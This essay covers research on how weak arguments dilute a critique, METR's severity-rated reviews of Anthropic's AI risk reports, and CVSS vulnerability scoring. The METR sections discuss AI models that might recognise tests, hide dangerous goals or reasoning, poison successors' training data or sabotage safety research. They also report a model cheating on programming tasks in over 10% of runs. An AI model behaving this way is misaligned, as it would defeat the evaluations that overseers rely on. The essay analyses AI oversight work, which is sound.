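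Highhouse, Freier and colleagues (2022), in *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction*, ran a preregistered study of 796 people with a task similar to the grade experiment's and did not find the effect. But *The Moral Dilution Effect* reports four studies, with 2,535 people in total, in which participants judged both good and bad characters less extremely when the descriptions included irrelevant details. The type of detail may matter too, since Peters and Rothbart (2000), in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, found that the result depends on how typical the details are of the person's group.

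### Adding and averaging

Unlike an irrelevant fact, a nitpick does concern the proposal, if only slightly. Whether it would be expected to weaken a critique depends on how readers combine points. In the adding model, readers add up the strengths of the points, so even a weak one helps. In the averaging model, they average those strengths, so a point weaker than the average of the others lowers their overall impression.

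Suppose a reader rates a critic's two objections 9 and 8 out of 10. The ratings add up to 17 and average 8.5. If the critic then makes a third objection that the reader rates 2, the sum rises to 19 but the average falls to about 6.3. The third objection therefore makes the critique stronger to a reader who adds the ratings and weaker to one who averages them.

Neither rule works for a decisive objection. In the earlier example with three safeguards, the stolen password makes the system too risky whether or not the critic also points out an error in the number of test runs. Experiments on dilution measure how convincing people find a set of points, which can differ from what the points establish.

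### Minor side effects in drug advertisements

American rules require drug advertisements to list common side effects as well as serious ones. *The unintended consequences of argument dilution in direct-to-consumer drug advertisements* (Sivanathan and Kakkar, 2017) reports six experiments, with 3,059 US participants, on how the longer list affects people's judgement.

In the first experiment, 804 people listened to a real advertisement for the antidepressant Cymbalta. Half heard the full 78-second version, and half heard a 75-second version that left out three minor side effects: nausea, dry mouth and constipation. Both groups heard the same serious side effects, then rated how serious and harmful the drug's side effects were on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.62 for the shorter version and 5.43 for the full one, so hearing about three extra harms made the drug seem slightly less harmful.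 People who heard the full version remembered more of the serious side effects, so inattention doesn't explain the difference.

Other experiments used written material about the real drugs Lunesta, Abilify and Concerta and an invented sleeping drug, with similar results. Sivanathan and Kakkar's combined estimate of the difference was 0.285 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much individual ratings vary). If the ratings follow a bell curve, there is about a 58% chance that a random person who saw only the serious side effects would rate them as more severe than a random person who saw the full list would. With no effect, the chance would be 50%. The effect is small, but it appeared in every experiment included in the estimate.

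The invented drug had four serious side effects, including memory loss and suicidal thoughts, which people rated 5.85. Adding headache and dry mouth lowered the rating to 5.52. If people would have rated those two at 2 on their own, a plain average of all six would have been lower still, at about 4.6. People apparently gave the minor side effects less weight than the serious ones, but still too much.

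When the researchers printed the serious side effects in large, bold red type, the rating returned to 5.84 even though the minor ones were still listed. A critic might get the same benefit by marking which objection is decisive and which are nitpicks, without leaving any out, but these experiments didn't test that.

Sivanathan and Kakkar also concluded that the full list made the drugs more attractive, but their evidence for this is weaker. People who thought the side effects were milder liked the drug more, though in three of the experiments the full list had no significant direct effect on the drug's attractiveness.

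In a later talk quoted by Temple Law School, Sivanathan said that by making more arguments "you do not strengthen your case, but rather you actively weaken it". The drug experiments don't support such a general claim, because the added points were all minor.

### Weak arguments and moderate ones

*The paradox of argument strength* (Obermaier and Koch, 2024, *Scientific Reports*) describes four experiments that varied the strength of the added arguments. Participants read a made-up news article, interview or Facebook post in favour of a project, then rated it from 1 to 5. Some saw one strong argument, and others saw the same argument after three or four weaker ones. For a new railway route, the strong argument was a journey 30 minutes shorter, and the weak ones were fewer curves, less noise and less vibration.

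The last column of the table gives the change in support in standard deviations. Obermaier and Koch report the figure for the swimming pool, and the others are calculated from the published averages.

| Project | People in the experiment | Strength of added arguments (1 to 5) | Support with the strong argument alone | Support with added arguments | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural centre | 153 | 3.21 | 3.88 | 4.22 | +0.45 |
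| Railway | 172 | 2.82 | 3.75 | 3.47 | −0.33 |
| Swimming pool | 118 | 2.27 | 4.32 | 4.04 | −0.39 |
| Health check, weak arguments | 123 | 1.58 | 3.56 | 3.11 | −0.45 |
| Health check, moderate arguments | same 123 | 3.35 | 3.56 | 4.07 | +0.54 |

Obermaier and Koch had intended the extra arguments for the cultural centre to be weak, but readers rated them as moderate. The researchers then guessed that moderate arguments help and clearly weak ones hurt. They tested this with the health check, where the strong argument was that doctors could detect heart disease early. The moderate arguments included savings for the health system and tips on diet. The weak ones included a free video about cholesterol and a chance to get out of one's daily routine. The results matched both predictions.

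Neither adding nor plain averaging explains these results. If readers had added up the strengths of the arguments, the weak ones should have helped a little, and if they had taken a plain average, the moderate ones should have hurt, since they were weaker than the strong one. Each argument may instead move the reader's current opinion towards its own strength, so that a moderate argument raises a low opinion and a weak one keeps it low. Obermaier and Koch didn't test which process was at work.

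Their evidence is also fairly thin. Each group had only 36 to 62 people, and the researchers used one-sided tests, which make it easier to confirm an effect in the expected direction. With an ordinary two-sided test, the drop in support for the railway would miss the usual 5% threshold for significance. The weak arguments always came first, and participants had little stake in the topics. Obermaier and Koch suggest that people who care more about a topic may find the same arguments stronger.

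The preprint *When Less is More* is closer to debates about AI, because its topics include AI regulation as well as legal reasoning. Its three studies tested whether people are less persuaded by a strong and a weak argument together than by the strong one alone. The first study found some sign of this, but the second failed to replicate it. In the third, adding a weak argument that went against people's initial position made the arguments less persuasive overall. The effect may therefore depend on what readers already believe, but one positive result after a failed replication is weak evidence for this.

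When a researcher asked 249 people whether many arguments or few would persuade better, 59% chose many, according to an article from the Rotman School of Management. *Fifteen Reasons You Should Read This Paper* (2025) found that giving many arguments makes a speaker seem more expert but also more intent on persuading. The Rotman article describes these as competing effects that might cancel out. If so, a critic with twenty good objections may persuade readers no better than one with five.

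### When readers are right to discount a critique

Readers can have a good reason to react badly to a weak point. If a critic would have mentioned any serious flaw, a critique that contains only a nitpick is evidence that the proposal has none.

Suppose a reader thinks a proposal has a 50% chance of having a fatal flaw. An expert critic finds and reports such a flaw 80% of the time and never invents one. If the expert reports only a nitpick, the chance of a fatal flaw falls to (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1), or about 17%. If the critic instead knows little about the subject, and finds a fatal flaw only 10% of the time but also never invents one, the chance falls only to about 47%.

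In *Damned by Faint Praise*, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) asked 95 students whether a university should accept an applicant named James to study mathematics. Some then read a reference from his maths teacher that said only that he was punctual and tried to look smart. Their opinion of James fell, and some explained that the teacher hadn't mentioned his ability in maths. The same comment had no reliable effect when it came from a tutor who met James once a term and wouldn't have known how good he was at maths.

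Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, tested this reasoning with 723 people in a game about five hidden sticks, each 1 to 9 inches long. A judge decides whether the average length is above or below 5 inches. A contestant who wants the judge to say "above" sees all the sticks and shows the judge one. If the contestant has shown the longest stick and it is only 6 inches long, the other four are no longer than that, so the average is probably below 5.

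About two thirds of the participants expected contestants to show their strongest evidence first. Weak evidence backfired with these people, whose average belief in the contestant's side was 34.7 on a scale where 50 meant undecided. Among the rest, the average was 50.1, so the evidence had no effect.

This inference justifies discounting a nitpick that stands alone, but not a strong objection that comes with a nitpick. Once the critic has reported a fatal flaw, the nitpick can't be a sign that they failed to find one. The students in the experiment by Harris and colleagues seem to have understood this, since their opinion of James rose when the remark about his punctuality followed strong praise for his mathematics. Averaging models predict that it would fall, because the remark was much weaker than the praise.

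A nitpick can still give readers a reason to doubt a strong objection that they can't check themselves. As the forum post *Important fact about how people evaluate sets of arguments* points out, a very bad argument is evidence that the person making it judges arguments poorly or is willing to use faulty ones to persuade. That person's best argument is then more likely to have a hidden flaw. Readers who can check the objection have much less need to consider the critic's reliability.

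Some dilution may also occur because participants reasonably assume that people mention only what matters. A participant who reads that a student plays tennis may suppose that the experimenter considers it relevant. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* (Igou and Bless, 2005) found that dilution disappeared when people had reason to doubt that the extra information was meant to be relevant. But *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?* (Kemmelmeier, 2007) reanalysed the same data and found weak support at best for this explanation.

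*Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* describes an experiment with simple images, where the researchers could check the accuracy of each judgement. People were accurate when they saw strong and weak evidence together, but they overestimated strong evidence shown alone. If readers treat arguments the same way, a critic who cuts a critique down to its best point may persuade them more than it should.

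### Lay readers and experts

The experiments on weak arguments tested students and members of the public, not expert reviewers of technical plans. Experts can better check a strong objection themselves, so a nitpick beside it should matter less to them, but these studies didn't test that.

The closest evidence about professionals comes from auditors, who look for signs of fraud in company accounts. *Mitigating the Dilution Effect in Auditors' Judgments Using a Frequency Response Mode* (Eilifsen, Kochetova and Messier, 2017) reviews experiments in which irrelevant facts about a company made auditors' estimates of fraud risk less extreme. Managers and partners were less prone to this than senior auditors, who rank below them. In two studies, holding auditors accountable didn't change the effect, whereas accountability had made it worse among Tetlock and Boettger's students.

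In their own two experiments, Eilifsen and colleagues had some auditors work with frequencies, such as the number of companies out of a thousand, and others with probabilities. Frequencies reduced dilution without eliminating it, and helped most when the irrelevant facts made the company look good. Experience and a better way of asking the question may protect professionals to some extent. But an irrelevant fact about a company is easier to recognise as useless than a correct but minor objection to a plan.

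## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Labeling objections by severity may keep the minor ones from diluting the serious ones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, labels its objections this way. Between October 2025 and May 2026, it reviewed three assessments by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, of the dangers of its own AI. METR disputed dozens of points in them but agreed with the main conclusion each time, and it never used its highest severity label.

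Anthropic's risk reports, like safety cases, present evidence and argue for a conclusion about how dangerous a system is. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) explains that Anthropic avoided the term "safety case" because it might imply that the company had met a level of risk fixed in advance, when it was only describing the level it believed existed. Without a fixed level, it is harder to judge how much an objection matters. A critic can refute the claim that a risk is below 1% by showing that it is 2%, but "very low" has no exact limit.

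### The three severity levels

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) defines each level by its effect on the report's key conclusion:

| Severity level | Effect |
|---|---|
| Minor | Very unlikely to change the key conclusion |
| Significant | Adds meaningful uncertainty about a claim or part of one, but in METR's view does not affect the key conclusion |
| Critical | Likely to affect the key conclusion |

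A critical issue corresponds roughly to a decisive objection and a significant issue to one that weakens the conclusion, while a minor issue is usually a nitpick. These levels depend on the particular conclusion being assessed, unlike the numerical scores that engineers give to software flaws, so METR can't grade an objection until it knows what the report has to establish.

### The pilot report of October 2025

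Anthropic's first report was a pilot covering Claude Opus 4 and, more briefly, Opus 4.1. It concerned sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic examined nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. It relied on three general claims:

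- Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that take more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- On complex tasks, it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next.

METR agreed with the claim about complex tasks, mostly agreed with the other two, and agreed with the overall conclusion.

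One issue METR raised was that Opus 4 might reliably complete hour-long software tasks if developers built a very expensive system around it, such as one that runs the model 1,000 times and takes a vote. Anthropic's limit of "tens of minutes" could therefore be literally false. METR rated the issue minor because such a system would be impractical, and because a model that could do hour-long software tasks would probably still be far too weak to pose a sabotage risk.

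METR raised a significant issue with the tests Anthropic used to look for dangerous behaviour, which show little if the model behaves well because it knows it is being tested. METR thought that training might have taught Opus 4 to recognise tests without writing down any reasoning about them. Anthropic's claim that the model couldn't hide its reasoning covered only complex tasks, and recognising a test might be simple. METR wrote that this "casts meaningful doubt on Anthropic's argument", which relied heavily on the tests. METR left open whether the model could recognise tests, but was less concerned about the consequences because of experience with earlier models and because Opus 4's abilities were very limited.

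METR called another significant issue "potentially load-bearing". Anthropic had argued, without explaining how it knew, that sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data would require complex actions. METR pointed out that existing models might be able to do either if a company took no precautions. METR still agreed that both risks were low for Opus 4.

An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 and 3, some of them new. At least 11 of the original 23 issues were removed, many because Anthropic had fixed them by revising its report. METR had also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that it expected the report's argument to depend on. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to leave out whatever its trainers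 penalise. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

METR also asked Anthropic to say which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence turned out differently or proved wrong. METR rated this request minor, but the answer would help with all the other ratings, because reviewers who don't know which premises the conclusion depends on have to guess which objections matter.

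### Claude Opus 4.6

On February 11, 2026, Anthropic gave METR a sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, followed by a revised version on March 3. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* covers the February version and describes two "major" disagreements, although that isn't one of its three levels.

One was about the evidence that the model had no dangerous goals. METR expected Opus 4.6 to recognise artificial test scenarios, and it knew of misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. On one set of long programming tasks, the model cheated in more than 10% of runs, probably over twice as often as its predecessor, though METR said the comparison wasn't rigorous. Such cheating is far less serious than sabotage, but the failure to catch it suggested that Anthropic might have missed other misbehaviour too.

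METR also thought Anthropic had little evidence of what Opus 4.6 could not do. The company's main evidence was a small survey of its staff, and it had made few falsifiable predictions about long tasks.

Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from its assessment. METR rated its agreement with this claim as "uncertain" and wrote that the evidence "does not convincingly add up" to strong support. It still agreed that the overall risk was very low.

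These two verdicts can be consistent. A model's ability to hide dangerous goals leads to harm only if the model has such goals and can act on them. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the model has dangerous goals and a 5% chance that it could do serious damage despite the safeguards. If the chance that it could hide its goals is 5%, the combined risk is 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.005%. If the chance that it could hide them is 50%, the risk is ten times higher, but still only 0.05%.

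But the three probabilities aren't independent. The evidence that the model lacks dangerous goals comes partly from Anthropic's assessment, which found none, but it would also have found none if the model could hide them. If this doubt raises the chance of dangerous goals from 2% to 10%, the risk becomes 0.25%, 50 times the original figure. METR partly filled this gap with evidence from outside the report. The public had used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident, and METR said it would have been less confident without that.

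METR removed two significant and six minor issues from its March review because Anthropic had revised its report. One significant issue was that Anthropic had considered only reinforcement learning as a likely source of dangerous goals, when earlier stages of training might also produce them. METR kept its rating of "uncertain". It recommends reading the February review, because that review assesses the report as METR first received it.

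METR downgraded or dropped some issues because of information that readers can't see. Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for any that might teach a model to seek power, and METR at first rated Anthropic's account of the scan as a significant issue. Anthropic then privately supplied more results. It also disclosed that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, but said that staff had checked these and found nothing more worrying in them than in the rest. METR lowered the issue to minor. It dropped three other issues from the February review because of Anthropic's private answers, though it listed them as resolved.

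Private information could also count against Anthropic. The company told METR that one of its experiments was flawed and had probably overstated the model's ability to complete suspicious tasks unnoticed. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

### The survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's broader Risk Report of February 2026 included a section on the risk that AI could take over scientific work, including AI research itself, and drive progress faster than people can handle. Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or any weaker Claude model automating research was very low. Most of Anthropic's tests of independent work had become too easy to measure the model's limits, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could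 replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools.

METR's May 2026 *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* identifies several flaws in the survey. One is that the lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 would have given this answer whether they thought the chance was 40% or 0.1%. METR rated this a significant issue.

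Five employees originally gave a higher answer. Three thought the model would probably reach this level, and two thought it already had. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of them had never directly answered the question. In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one had given no clear answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this, so it left the issue out of an updated version of its review.

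METR also objected to Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because AI couldn't yet fully automate research. METR replied that AI could speed up progress enormously without full automation, for example by doing all the engineering and experiments while people chose the direction. It rated this issue significant too, and a better survey wouldn't have answered this objection.

METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence was "inadequate" to establish that the risk was very low, and that it would probably have disagreed with that claim based on this evidence alone. It agreed only because it had tested Opus 4.6 itself and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating an important field.

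Such evidence can make the conclusion much safer, even if the survey is worthless. Suppose that before the release there was a 10% chance that the model could automate a dangerous field of research, and a 90% chance that, if it could, someone would notice within a few months. If nobody has noticed by then, the chance that it can falls to (0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9), or about 1%.

This also explains why METR didn't use the "critical" label. METR wrote that without the outside evidence, it would have asked for much more information and would have rated some issues critical if Anthropic hadn't provided enough. The severity would have been higher even though the issues and Anthropic's argument were the same. METR's levels measure how much an objection changes METR's belief in the conclusion, not how much it damages the argument. If the key conclusion had been that Anthropic's own evidence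 showed the risk to be very low, at least one of METR's objections would have been decisive.

Anthropic could repair its argument for Opus 4.6 by adding METR's tests and the record of public use. This would take little work, but it works only after release, because a company deciding whether to release a model has no record of its public use. A model kept for internal use never has such a record, and Anthropic's next risk report included one such model.

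### Whether significant issues add up

METR gives a claim its "critical" rating only if at least one issue is severe enough by itself, no matter how many significant issues there are. The table shows how many issues METR listed in each review.

| Review | Minor issues | Significant issues | METR's view of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot report, October 2025 | 9 | 3 | Supports the conclusion |
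| Opus 4.6 report, February version | 15 | 8 | Several claims are weak |
| Opus 4.6 report, March version | 9 | 6 | Several claims are weak |
| Automated research, original review | 4 | 5 | Inadequate |
| Automated research, updated review | 3 | 4 | Inadequate |

The argument METR judged most harshly had the fewest issues, partly because it was short and depended mainly on the survey. The number of issues is therefore a poor guide to whether an argument works.

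Several significant issues can together overturn a conclusion even if none is likely to do so alone. Suppose each of the eight in the February review independently had a 10% chance of overturning the conclusion. The chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%.

The eight issues weren't independent, however. METR doubted that Anthropic's tests would detect dangerous goals, and several of the issues followed from that doubt. One was that Anthropic had relied on the same tests to assess three of the eight routes to sabotage. If all eight issues depended on a single question, the chance of overturning the conclusion would stay at 10%. METR deals with this by judging each claim as a whole as well as listing the issues, but it gives no rule for deriving the verdict from the issues.

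*Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for safety cases, is stricter because it requires the developer to answer or remove every potential defeater and openly accept the risk from any remaining doubt. A significant issue in a METR review is also a remaining doubt, but METR decides that the conclusion holds despite it. Anthropic doesn't have to answer the objection or say how much risk it adds.

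The difference matters most for the claim that METR rated "uncertain". Under the rule that an unresolved defeater leaves its target without support, Anthropic couldn't have used that claim to support anything else until it had answered METR's objections. METR's approach is more lenient because it accepts support from any source, including ones Anthropic didn't use. That makes sense for someone who wants to know whether Opus 4.6 is dangerous, but the stricter rule is better for deciding whether a developer has shown, before release, that its next model is safe.

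### The same issue in a stronger model

METR's severity levels apply to one model at a time. In October 2025 the possibility of Opus 4 recognising tests was a significant issue, but the model's weakness made it less worrying. Four months later, the same possibility was central to METR's main disagreement about Opus 4.6. By August 2026 Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed among its limitations that models might recognise tests more often than the company believed. The objection had hardly changed, but Anthropic could rely less on the models' weakness to answer it as they improved.

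Anthropic's risk report for Opus 4.6 stated the conditions under which its argument would still apply to later models. METR mostly agreed, but it wanted Anthropic to restore a condition from the pilot report. That condition required that no other major AI developer use a Claude model at scale in a way that gives the model more opportunities for sabotage than it has at Anthropic. METR rated the omission a significant issue because another company might have weaker safeguards.

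METR's objection about faster research also became more important. By August, Anthropic's threshold for this risk was AI doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic treats the threshold as a possible early warning, not as proof that a catastrophe is near. It publicly reported that AI had sped up progress considerably, but by less than the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report, where it added that the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators.

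In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is a nitpick if the question is whether a catastrophe is likely, but it could be decisive if the question is whether Anthropic's policy now calls for stronger precautions, because a 2% error in the estimate could change the answer.

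METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and thought it a substantial advance over an earlier model, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers. METR thought the new model probably couldn't fully automate AI research and development, but was unsure. The May objection was that this finding alone isn't enough to make the risk low.

### Anthropic's response and Mowshowitz's complaint

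Bowman and colleagues wrote that they largely agreed with METR's review of the pilot report and with a separate internal review, but didn't endorse every concern. They thought more time and discussion could have resolved some of the disagreements, but chose to publish without waiting for consensus. They also said the reviews had helped persuade Anthropic to change its training so that a model's written reasoning would record its thinking more faithfully.

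In its August 2026 report, Anthropic partly met METR's request to identify the critical evidence. The report's first claim was that Anthropic's models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as reasoning in ways that people can't follow. Anthropic acknowledged that if this were false, many of its other claims would fail.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought the claim was probably true for now but doubted the evidence for it. Much of that evidence came from tests, and a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise a test and hide them. He wrote that at several points in the report Anthropic "essentially concedes versions of my objections" but leaves its conclusions unchanged. The report's list of limitations, for example, includes the possibility that the models' covert capabilities are stronger than Anthropic believes.

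Conceding an objection doesn't always require changing the conclusion, and METR's significant issues are by definition objections that don't overturn it. Anthropic also gave its doubts some weight. It raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. But it also said that its arguments probably still supported "very low". Mowshowitz pointed out that this couldn't be right, because Anthropic had rated one part of the risk, from people deliberately making a model misaligned, as "low", and the total can't be lower than one of its parts.

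Mowshowitz leaned towards calling the risk "medium". He added that nobody had strictly defined "very low", "low" and "medium", so the final rating was bound to be "kind of vibey". That makes his complaint hard to settle. If Anthropic had said how much each conceded doubt added to the risk, and how much added risk would raise the rating by a level, readers could check whether the conclusion should have changed.

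The report also made Mowshowitz modestly less confident that the risk was low, even though most of its arguments favoured that conclusion. He assumed Anthropic had presented the best arguments it could find, and he had expected them to be stronger. People in the experiments on weak evidence reasoned the same way when they expected a contestant to show the strongest evidence first.

### What confidentiality does to a review

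METR needs private information to judge many of Anthropic's claims, and it gets access by agreeing to keep that information secret. For the 2025 review, a nondisclosure agreement let Anthropic inspect the text before publication. METR understood that this was meant to prevent leaks, and Anthropic requested no changes. For the Opus 4.6 reviews, Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication. Anthropic didn't use the veto, but METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how the model's training had changed.

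A veto can influence a review even if the company never uses it, because reviewers may soften their criticism to avoid one. METR's verdicts give little sign of this, since METR judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate and published that judgement even though Anthropic held a veto. METR was also free to say that a review was in progress, so people could have noticed if it was never published.

METR also had difficulty checking what Anthropic told it. This matters because an issue that seems resolved in private correspondence may not be if the company's answer is inaccurate. For the pilot report, METR wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's answers to its checklist, but by publication it had interviewed only one, who gave no reason to doubt the answers. In assessing the argument, METR also relied on Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4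 than into earlier models, which it couldn't directly verify.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't independent enough to hold Anthropic to account. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks that rules like those for accountants would probably force METR to stop reviewing Anthropic, and notes that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has given METR. These are good reasons to want other reviewers as well. They don't show that any particular severity rating was wrong, and readers can dispute many of the ratings because METR has published its reasons.

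In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) still followed the old terms. The reviewers describe it as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change any of their conclusions during the publication process.

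With greater access, METR saw much more evidence but could publish less of it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and say when redactions affected them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have judged the same issues more or less severely.

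## Severity scores for software vulnerabilities

METR's three severity levels depend on the conclusion under review, but security engineers usually rate a software flaw without knowing who uses the software or why. They have rated so many flaws that researchers can check whether raters agree. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists publicly reported vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could use to steal or alter data or to disrupt a system. Each has a CVE identifier, and most have a severity score from 0 to 10.

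The nonprofit Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) maintains the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which produces the scores. A rater chooses a value for each of eight metrics, and a formula turns these values into a number.

### The formula in version 3.1

Seven of the eight metrics in version 3.1 have these values:

| Metric | What it measures | Values |
|---|---|---|
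| Attack Vector (AV) | Where the attacker must be | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User Interaction (UI) | Whether somebody else must do something, such as open a file | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
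| Confidentiality (C), Integrity (I), Availability (A) | How badly the attack exposes data, corrupts it or stops the system from working | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

The eighth metric, Scope, records whether the attack can affect anything beyond the security boundary of the flawed component. If it can't, the formula is:

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

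score = impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

If the impact is zero, the score is zero. If the attack crosses the boundary, the formula calculates impact differently and multiplies the sum by 1.08.

Suppose an attacker can exploit a flaw over the network, with low complexity, no privileges and no help from a user, and the impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability is high. The impact subscore is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³), or 5.87. The exploitability subscore is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89. The sum is 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8. The table shows how the score changes if one metric changes.

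| Flaw | Impact | Exploitability | Score | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 5.87 | 3.89 | 9.8 | Critical |
| Attacker needs low privileges | 5.87 | 2.84 | 8.8 | High |
| Attack complexity is high, no privileges needed | 5.87 | 2.22 | 8.1 | High |

Scores of 9.0 and above are critical, 7.0 to 8.9 high, 4.0 to 6.9 medium and 0.1 to 3.9 low.

The constants come from expert judgement. FIRST's specialists assigned severity levels to a set of real vulnerabilities, then worked with the consultancy Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until it roughly reproduced those levels. Mell, Spring and colleagues tested the result in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (2022) by asking 12 of these specialists to compare 66 common combinations of metric values, which cover 90% of the flaws in the NVD. The formula's scores were on average 0.13 points, and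 at most 0.40, away from the nearest set of scores consistent with the experts' combined judgements.

So the formula represents the experts' opinion well, but the test couldn't show that their opinion is right. The announcement of Mell and colleagues' draft acknowledged that ground truth for the measurements "has not been available" and asked readers to suggest data that could provide it.

### Severity and risk

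FIRST warns that CVSS measures severity, not risk. The base score assumes a reasonable worst case and leaves out the likelihood of an attack. It also adds impact to exploitability, whereas a risk calculation would multiply the damage by its probability. A flaw can have a high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability but be as hard to exploit as the metrics allow. The attacker must physically touch the machine, already have high privileges, get help from a user and overcome high attack complexity. The exploitability subscore is then only 0.12, but the flaw still has a base score of 6.0 out of 10.

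Optional metrics adjust the score for time and place. If nobody has written working attack code and the vendor has released a complete fix, the 9.8 falls to 9.8 × 0.91 × 0.95, or 8.5. The fix alone removes only 5% of the score. That makes sense as a warning to people who haven't installed the fix, but the score doesn't measure how difficult or expensive the fix is to install. If a company runs the same software with so few permissions that an attacker could do only limited damage, its adjusted score is 7.3.

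Many organisations never make these adjustments. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues surveyed 196 CVSS users for *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024) and found that only 55% used the optional scores at work, although 70% wanted to adapt the base score with at least one of them.

### What version 4.0 changed

FIRST released *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* in 2023. It drops the Scope metric and has raters assess damage to the vulnerable system separately from damage to other systems. It also splits required user interaction into passive and active, and adds a metric called Attack Requirements for conditions that must hold in the target system. New labels show which kinds of metric went into a score. CVSS-B means the base metrics alone, and CVSS-BTE means the threat and environmental metrics are included too. Threat and environmental metrics default to their most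 severe values unless somebody supplies information about them (FIRST, 2023).

Version 4.0 can change a flaw's rating even when nobody has learned anything new about the flaw. The security company Checkmarx gives the example of a flaw that lets an attacker take over a server by winning a race condition, which means getting the timing of two operations right. In version 3.1 it scores 8.1, like the flaw with high complexity in the table. Version 4.0 counts the timing under Attack Requirements and rates the complexity as low, which raises the score to 9.2. A company that immediately fixes only critical flaws would now fix this one immediately.

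### How well raters agree

Wunder and colleagues gave each participant four vulnerabilities to rate. Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of them again, and 68% put at least one in a different severity category. Depending on the vulnerability, between about 35% and 55% of those who rated it again changed their rating. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 24 were lower than before, 27 were higher and 67 were the same. Participants were inconsistent, but there is little sign that they had become stricter or more lenient overall.

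The study concentrated on three metrics that experienced raters had said were hard to apply.

About 70% of respondents rated the Attack Vector of a flaw in the Chrome browser as "network", and 30% rated it as "local". The malicious code arrives over the internet but runs on the victim's computer, so both answers seem reasonable. FIRST's guidance favours "network" for Chrome but "local" for a similar flaw in Adobe Acrobat, because a separate program passes the malicious document to Acrobat. About 40% of respondents chose "network" for the Acrobat flaw.

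Some attacks put malicious code in a web page, where it runs whenever someone visits. FIRST counts the visit as user interaction, but only 58% of participants did. If such a flaw requires no privileges, crosses a security boundary and has a low impact on confidentiality and integrity, it scores 6.1 (medium) with user interaction and 7.2 (high) without it. Version 4.0 distinguishes passive from active interaction, which may help with such cases.

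Many participants found the definition of scope confusing, and one wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." For every flaw in the study, about 60% said the scope was unchanged and 40% said it changed.

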